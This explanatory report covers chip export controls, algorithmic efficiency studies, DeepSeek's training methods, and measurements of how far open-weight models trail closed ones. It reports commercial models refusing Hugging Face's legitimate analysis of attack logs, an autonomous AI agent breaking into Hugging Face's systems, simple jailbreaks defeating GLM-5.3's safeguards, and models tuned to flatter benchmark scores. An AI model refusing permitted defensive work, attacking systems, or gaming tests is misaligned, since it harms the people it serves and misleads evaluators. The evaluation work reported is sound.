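
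Chinese releases weaken the case for withholding American models. Commey remarks that American chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Once a state adversary has an adequate substitute, withholding an American model no longer limits that adversary and may only deprive defenders of a tool. Commey's formal model doesn't handle such releases well because it assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas published weights reach both on the same day. Its baseline also assumes that published weights can be used immediately, which is a poor fit for an AI model that needs 64 chips. When Commey allows for delays, immediate publication beats giving defenders early access only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

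An incident in July 2026 shows how open models can help defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, the kind of Chinese developer that chip controls slow down. Commey cautions that no one has run a matched comparison, so GLM 5.2's exact contribution is unknown.

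## Experiments on whether better algorithms can replace chips

A country short of chips gets one finished model from published weights, but published methods might help it for longer by letting it get more out of every chip it has. The delay estimates in the previous section assumed that such a country gains as much from new methods as the leaders do. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this assumption, mostly by training small models with and without particular innovations.

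### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express the value of a method as its compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the compute that the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute that the new method needs:

CEG = C_old / C_new.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked this out for rotary position embeddings, a technique that encodes how far apart the tokens in a text are. The technique's inventors had compared a 65-million-weight model that used it with BERT, a 110-million-weight Google model that did not. Both trained for 100,000 steps and did about equally well on language tests. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times steps, so

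CEG = (110 million × 100,000) / (65 million × 100,000) ≈ 1.7.

The estimate is rough, because it ignores any difference in the training data.

Sanderson and colleagues call a technique compute-independent if it gives the same gain at every scale, which would make it as useful to a company with a hundred chips as to one with a hundred thousand. A compute-dependent technique helps in large training runs but helps little or even does harm in small ones. To test the distinction, they trained a small language model in two sizes for 50,000 steps, adding one technique at a time, and compared how many steps each version and the unmodified model needed to reach the same loss (the error in predicting text).

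| Change to the model | CEG at 50 million weights | CEG at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less data per token) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

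Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can slow progress but can't stop it, since the first three techniques work even on very little hardware. The results support a weaker version of this. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show where the decline stops. The last two rows of the table also seem inconsistent with the paper's definition of gain. At 110 million weights, both kinds of attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1. If so, they began to help earlier than the table suggests.

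CEG also doesn't count some savings that matter to a developer with few chips. FlashAttention scored 1.00 on the larger model because it performs the same operations, yet it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### How much past progress depended on scale

An Epoch AI estimate implied that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) then tested the main innovations of that period on small models and found a combined gain of 7.9×. Adding published estimates for techniques they did not test raised the gain to about 76×.

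Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with compute. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design that it replaced, over a range of sizes up to about 29 million weights. In each case they fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. The transformer therefore pulls further ahead as training runs grow. The figures from Epoch AI in the previous section, on the transformer's growing advantage, come from an earlier version of this work.

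Extending the curves to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360×:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with the transformer
- 3.7× from a better division of compute between model size and training data, which matters mainly in large runs
- 2.6× from everything else

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations and the extrapolation goes about 100,000 times further. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total between 485× and 35,860×. Epoch AI also objects to the extrapolation and adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

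The fitted exponents show what this would mean for a country under chip controls. A transformer trained with C operations matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to C^1.39, since 0.093 / 0.067 ≈ 1.39. Measured in LSTM terms, a twentyfold shortage of chips becomes a 64-fold shortage of effective compute (20^1.39 ≈ 64). But the leaders' effective compute also grows faster, by 9.3× a year instead of 5× (5^1.39 ≈ 9.3). The delay is then

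log 64 / log 9.3 ≈ 1.86 years, or 22 months.

This equals the delay with no software progress, because the exponent cancels out. Purely scale-dependent methods improve everyone's models without helping the restricted country close the gap.

Some progress does reach small developers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, which an H100 at peak speed performs in under three hours, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains overlap, so together they gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, a later version of the Allen Institute's open-source model, so anyone could have used it.

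If software improved 1.57× a year for everyone and the leaders' raw compute grew 5× a year, a country with a twentieth of the compute would be about 17 months behind, compared with 13 months if software improved 3× a year. These runs were too small to capture techniques that help only at scale, and the tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data may also matter less to large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

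Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the exam scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with the compute used to train them. Between the best early model and the best late one, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Compute accounted for 77% of the early model's performance and 88% of the late model's.

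Below the frontier, ideas replaced much more hardware. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also estimate that DeepSeek turns compute into performance 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Part of such an advantage can come from training on a stronger model's outputs rather than from better algorithms.

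Neil Thompson worked on both this study and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so the two are not wholly independent, but they use different data. The study estimates compute from model size and the number of training tokens, so it provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

### Finding new methods with few chips

A restricted developer also needs to know which methods work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if every research team had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations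 on one machine with eight chips, which one H100 at peak speed could do in about eleven hours.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The count is biased toward this conclusion because it covers only successful, published experiments and omits much of the later work of confirming that a method works in a large run. Hardware requirements are also rising. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, which is still a small cluster for a large Chinese company.

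Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used laboratories' spending to study the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily research labour can replace research compute. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve rapidly without more chips, but σ also matters for export controls. If it is above 1, a country with many researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, whereas if it is near 0, additional researchers achieve almost nothing without more compute.

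Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. The first version of their model estimates σ from the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Over the decade compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which means that if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a laboratory would use six times as much compute per employee. In this version, chips and researchers are good substitutes.

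The second version assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. What counts is then the number of such experiments, K/T, where T is the compute used to train the laboratory's main models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The equation gains a term for T:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T.

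Now the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chips and researchers are complements, like a lorry and its driver.

The two versions give different results because growth in compute has a different effect in each. In the first, a laboratory with a hundred times more compute can do a hundred times more research. In the second, it can run no more experiments than before if its main models have also become a hundred times larger.

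The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every laboratory and every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. K is therefore T/3, so T appears on both sides of the second equation and the number of experiments per laboratory is constant by assumption. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version is also fragile, because σ falls from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89) when compute prices are calculated differently.

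Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments slows progress, but does not model it. The answer probably depends on the method, since a test on a small model reveals most of what there is to know about layer normalisation but much less about the transformer.

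### What DeepSeek's papers published

DeepSeek worked with less capable chips than its American rivals and described in detail how it used them efficiently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers sparse mixture-of-experts, multi-head latent attention and low-precision training, and the paper on R1 covers reinforcement learning for reasoning.

**Sparse mixture-of-experts** saves operations by using only part of the model for each token. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, only the few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results. During training, the developer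 has to stop the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts. DeepSeek does this by adjusting the scores of experts that receive too many or too few tokens.

Sanderson and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model of this kind that matched Meta's Llama 2 with 40% of the compute. DeepSeek has since taken this design much further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network that uses only 8 billion per input token and 16 billion per output token.

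A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for every expert, and it needs fast links between chips because the experts are spread across them. Laboratories with more chips probably gain more from this design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain over ordinary transformers at 7× and 20×, and in both the gain grows with compute.

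**Multi-head latent attention** saves memory when a model is running. In the attention step, the model compares each new token with lists of numbers called keys, which represent the earlier tokens, and then draws on matching lists called values. It stores both for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again, but in a long conversation they can fill the chip's memory. Latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short list, stores only that list, and expands it when needed.

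DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, while ordinary attention of the same dimensions would store 32,768. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many other developers already used simpler ways to reduce this memory, such as multi-query attention.

The saving matters most where memory is the bottleneck, as it often is in inference. Any company that runs models on long documents benefits, including those with plenty of chips. DeepSeek's later models add further compression. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that V4 also shrinks the store fourfold along the length of the text and then uses only the most relevant blocks.

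**Low-precision training** saves time and memory on each operation. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the space, and an H100 processes them twice as fast. But they can represent only 256 different values, so rounding errors build up. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes three ways the company limits these errors. DeepSeek scales small groups of numbers separately, adds up intermediate results in 32 bits, and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

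DeepSeek first tried its 8-bit training method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion weights, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the error stayed within 0.25% in tests against 16-bit training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the need for such an elaborate scheme suggests earlier attempts at 8-bit training were not economical, and calls for rigorous checks that new methods match 16-bit training.

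The number of operations stays the same, so the strict compute-equivalent gain is 1. TPP, the measure in the US export rules, doesn't reflect the saving either. Any laboratory whose chips handle 8-bit numbers can use the method, and those that train the largest models save the most chips.

**Reinforcement learning for reasoning** improves an existing model. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics exercise, and has it write a group of solutions. A program scores each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the solutions scoring above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

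An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the expected score. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, instead uses the average score of a group of solutions to the same problem, which saves the memory and compute that the second model would need. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science tests by as much as they would have with about 10× more training compute. Training these models still requires a lot of inference, because the model has to write many solutions to every problem.

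A laboratory with more chips can generate more solutions and start from a stronger model. The starting model matters because one that never solves a problem gets the same score for every attempt and learns nothing from it. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scales but calls the evidence inconclusive.

### What small tests can show about frontier training

Small experiments are good for identifying techniques that help small developers, because they test them under those developers' conditions. They can also show a trend, such as the transformer's lead over the LSTM widening with each increase in size. If a new method's scaling curve has the same slope as the old one's, a small test may be enough.

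Small experiments are much less reliable guides to the frontier. GPT-3's training run in 2020 was already 30,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small models but hurt performance with enough compute. Other ideas may look useless in small runs, so a laboratory limited to such runs would discard them. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has served to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't appear in runs too small to break down.

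The comparison is also uncertain because settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, can decide which of two methods looks better. Researchers have spent years tuning large transformers but very little time tuning large LSTMs, so better tuning may explain part of the measured gap.

Large laboratories therefore test an idea at several sizes before they commit a major training run to it, as DeepSeek did with 8-bit training. These intermediate tests are expensive, and they are where open publication saves the most for a developer with few chips. Once DeepSeek had published a working 671-billion-weight model trained largely in 8 bits, other laboratories knew that the method worked at that size without running the tests themselves.

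## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests and converting the difference in scores into months. Training experiments help explain why a developer with few chips might fall behind, but they can't measure the gap between finished models. By late 2026, most estimates of the lag were between two and ten months. Much of the spread comes from evaluators' choices about which tests to use, which models to include and what date to measure the lag from.

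### Turning test scores into months

One test is a poor basis for comparison, because models soon reach its ceiling and evaluators rarely run every model on it. So they first build a common scale from many tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, describes one way to do this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China.) The method, item response theory, comes from the grading of human exams. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

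p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model solves a task half the time when its capability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because every task is on the same scale. In CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91% of the time.

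An open model's lag at release is the number of days between the first day a closed model scored at least as well and the day the developer published the open model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

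| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model released when the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

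The lags come from Raschka. In the first three rows, the closed model in the last column was identified by counting back the lag from the open model's release date.

An open model's lag behind closed models is smallest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days apart. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in between, its lag would have grown from 95 days to 194, averaging about 145 days, or nearly five months. Estimates of two to three months and of four to five months can therefore describe the same models.

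### Estimates of the general lag

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. DeepSeek-V2, for example, caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 after about 14 months. In October 2025 Epoch published a much lower estimate based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January 2023 to October 2025, open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

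The second figure also averages over 2023 and 2024, so the two figures don't show that the lag of open models shrank from a year to three months. The lag also varied widely within that period. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but open models fell behind again when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI's next estimate covered 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The lag is slightly longer than the October 2025 estimate, but the method had changed and four months is well within the earlier interval.

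The estimated lag differs more between matching rules than between the two dates. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. Under this rule, an open model that probably trails can count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six.

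Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows the effect of the stricter rule. It scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. Closed models had passed K2.6's level by the second date, so on 28 May 2026 K2.6 was at least 191 days behind, a little over six months. The gap in points also fits the stricter rule better. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

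Whether a test is public or private makes an even bigger difference. An independent analysis in 2026 covered nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions model developers can't see. For each benchmark, it used a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Across about 110 crossings, open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

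This design can either understate or overstate the gap. It counts only gaps that an open model has already closed, so the average leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached, however long ago a closed model passed them. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower their scores. Some of the private tests are also not fully private, and closed developers have had better access to them. The size of the difference between public and private tests is therefore uncertain, though CAISI found a similar pattern in its own tests.

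Trend lines are even less reliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an almost constant gap of just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 368 points and the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

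Some observers expect the lag to grow. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast a lag of up to nine months if tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation hold Chinese developers back. On Artificial Analysis' main index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the drop since the summer reflects the new mix of tests. The nine-month figure is a forecast, whereas the 93-day lag was measured on a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time.

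### Estimates for hacking skills

Governments have tested hacking ability more closely than any other skill, because a capable model without safeguards could help criminals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from exercises a data analyst could do to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

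Open models lagged further behind on longer tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall either from lacking a hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

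The combined results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in UK AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. The results may slightly overstate the lag because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking and found them similar, which implies a lag of about four months. Across all skills, it rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so the lag was six months. Open models were then closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

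By October the order had reversed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of hacking tests. The best open-weight model on it, Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The most likely explanation is a jump in the abilities of closed models. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of its largest gains ever, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same gains.

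GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of the jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete working attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their five months is the time until an open model could do a certain kind of task at all, while Barry's six to seven months is the time until an open model scored equally across many tasks.

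Few skills other than hacking have their own lag estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was, by the company's account, the largest open-weight system yet. AKE reported in *China* (2026) that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. The release revived a debate in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models as well as chips.

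Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies run the strongest models and can screen their users, and that an open-weight model near the frontier breaks this assumption. Clark, who works at Anthropic, also suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks and that this had somewhat reduced its general ability.

The US and British governments tested Kimi K3's hacking skills within a week of its launch. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes.

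| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was thus the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, but still far behind the closed leaders. It failed completely at the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, while the best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network in The Last Ones has no defenders, and its designers deliberately left a path through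 it.

Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only some tests, so the overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. Small differences between reports also mean little, since CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, rather than 24%. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so other researchers can repeat and extend the tests.

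A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department did not publish the results for months.

### What distorts the comparison

Public tests tend to flatter open models. Their questions and answers circulate online, so they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its scores on them rise. Epoch AI thinks that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that view:

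| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | no | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Zhipu said GLM-5.2 scored roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote itself.

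Training on public questions may explain the pattern, but so may difficulty, since PortBench is harder than the other three tests. When every leading model scores above 97% in mathematics, an open model can look level with the frontier because the test has too few hard questions to separate them. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks. They also compare models without using tests. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

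Closed developers also distort the figures by keeping strong models to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a lag measured from the sale date is three months too short. An index of publicly available models omits Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations in April 2026. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn of this distortion, but neither can say how large it is, because outsiders rarely know when a laboratory finished a model.

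Because of distillation, the lag partly measures access to closed models. Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general scores would predict. This may be because American models often refuse to help with attacks, which leaves little for another developer to copy, but nobody has tested this on K3.

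The capability lag can overstate how much more useful closed models are to attackers. CAISI and UK AISI measured the American models' maximum capabilities with the outer safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A criminal may therefore get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from the latest closed one.

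### What the lag means for chip controls

A short lag limits what chip controls can deny to a country. Anyone with enough hardware to run K3.1 Pro can use a model that matches the best public closed model of early September, at least on Artificial Analysis' tests. Lags of three to ten months are a strong argument against the controls if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of a rival's hands for years, but a few months can still matter if the aim is to give defenders time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Anyone who could do this with a closed model half a year earlier had those six months to prepare.

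The measurements don't show whether the controls have worked, because there is no way to observe 2026 without them. By the estimates above, a twentyfold shortage of chips should put a country about 13 months behind, but the measured lag is only eight to ten months even on private tests. The lag alone can't show how much of the difference is due to distillation.

A model's score also doesn't measure how many people can use it. K3's score would be the same whether Moonshot could run one copy or a million. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot came close to the frontier with a model that takes a lot of compute to run, and a chip shortage limits the use of such models most.

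Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A company with a few such cards may therefore be up to a year behind, while one with a data centre is three months behind.

The controls can slow open models everywhere only while Chinese laboratories publish the best ones, as they still did in December 2026 by Raschka's measure. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days more than K3.1 Pro. This gap limits how much the controls can slow open models, because if they held Chinese laboratories back by more than 84 days, users in Brazil or Beijing could switch to Ergo.

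## Records of who uses and builds on open models

If open models drive innovation, developers should be using them for serious work and building new models from them. Test scores measure only what a model can do, but companies that route requests between models count the tokens each model handles, and Hugging Face counts downloads and derivative models. These figures changed so much in 2026 that some conclusions from 2025 no longer hold.

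### Closed models led in 2025 despite their prices

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of open and closed models through one account. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model and charges a fee of about 5%. It also publishes how many tokens each model processes, so economists use its data to compare open and closed models.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily figures from OpenRouter for May to September 2025 and counts every open-weight model as open. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the highest revenue of any open developer.

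The difference in test scores was much smaller. On average, open models scored 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 83% as high on a programming test. Open models cost 87% less, at $0.23 per million tokens compared with $1.86. Nagle and Yue attribute the low price mainly to competition, because anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

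To see how much openness itself mattered, Nagle and Yue fitted the equation

log(tokens) = β₁ × log(price) + β₂ × (test scores) + β₃ × (open) + error.

The estimates of β₃ ran from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means an open model got 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed model with the same price and scores (e^(−1.0) ≈ 0.37 and e^(−2.1) ≈ 0.12). The estimates are not statistically significant in the versions that let test scores matter differently for open and closed models. They also can't show why users chose open models less.

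### The estimate of $24.8 billion in lost savings

Nagle and Yue then estimated what this preference cost. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both score and price. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. They calculated the savings from moving all of each closed model's tokens to the open one. Depending on how they chose among several suitable open models, the switch would have saved 57.4%, 70.6% or 80.0% of all spending on OpenRouter.

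To extend this to the whole market, they needed its size. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, had surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies about the first half of 2025, and Nagle and Yue projected its figure to the full year:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion.

Two other ways of sizing the market raise the middle estimate to $30.2 billion and $42.6 billion.

The calculation assumes that users care only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users may also care about reliability, security or having a supplier they can hold responsible, and there is some evidence that they do. Lisk (2026) estimated from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data that when a model's price rises by 1%, use of another model of the same kind (open or closed) rises by about 0.13% on average, while use of a model of the other kind rises by only 0.008%. Most users evidently don't treat open and closed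 models as interchangeable.

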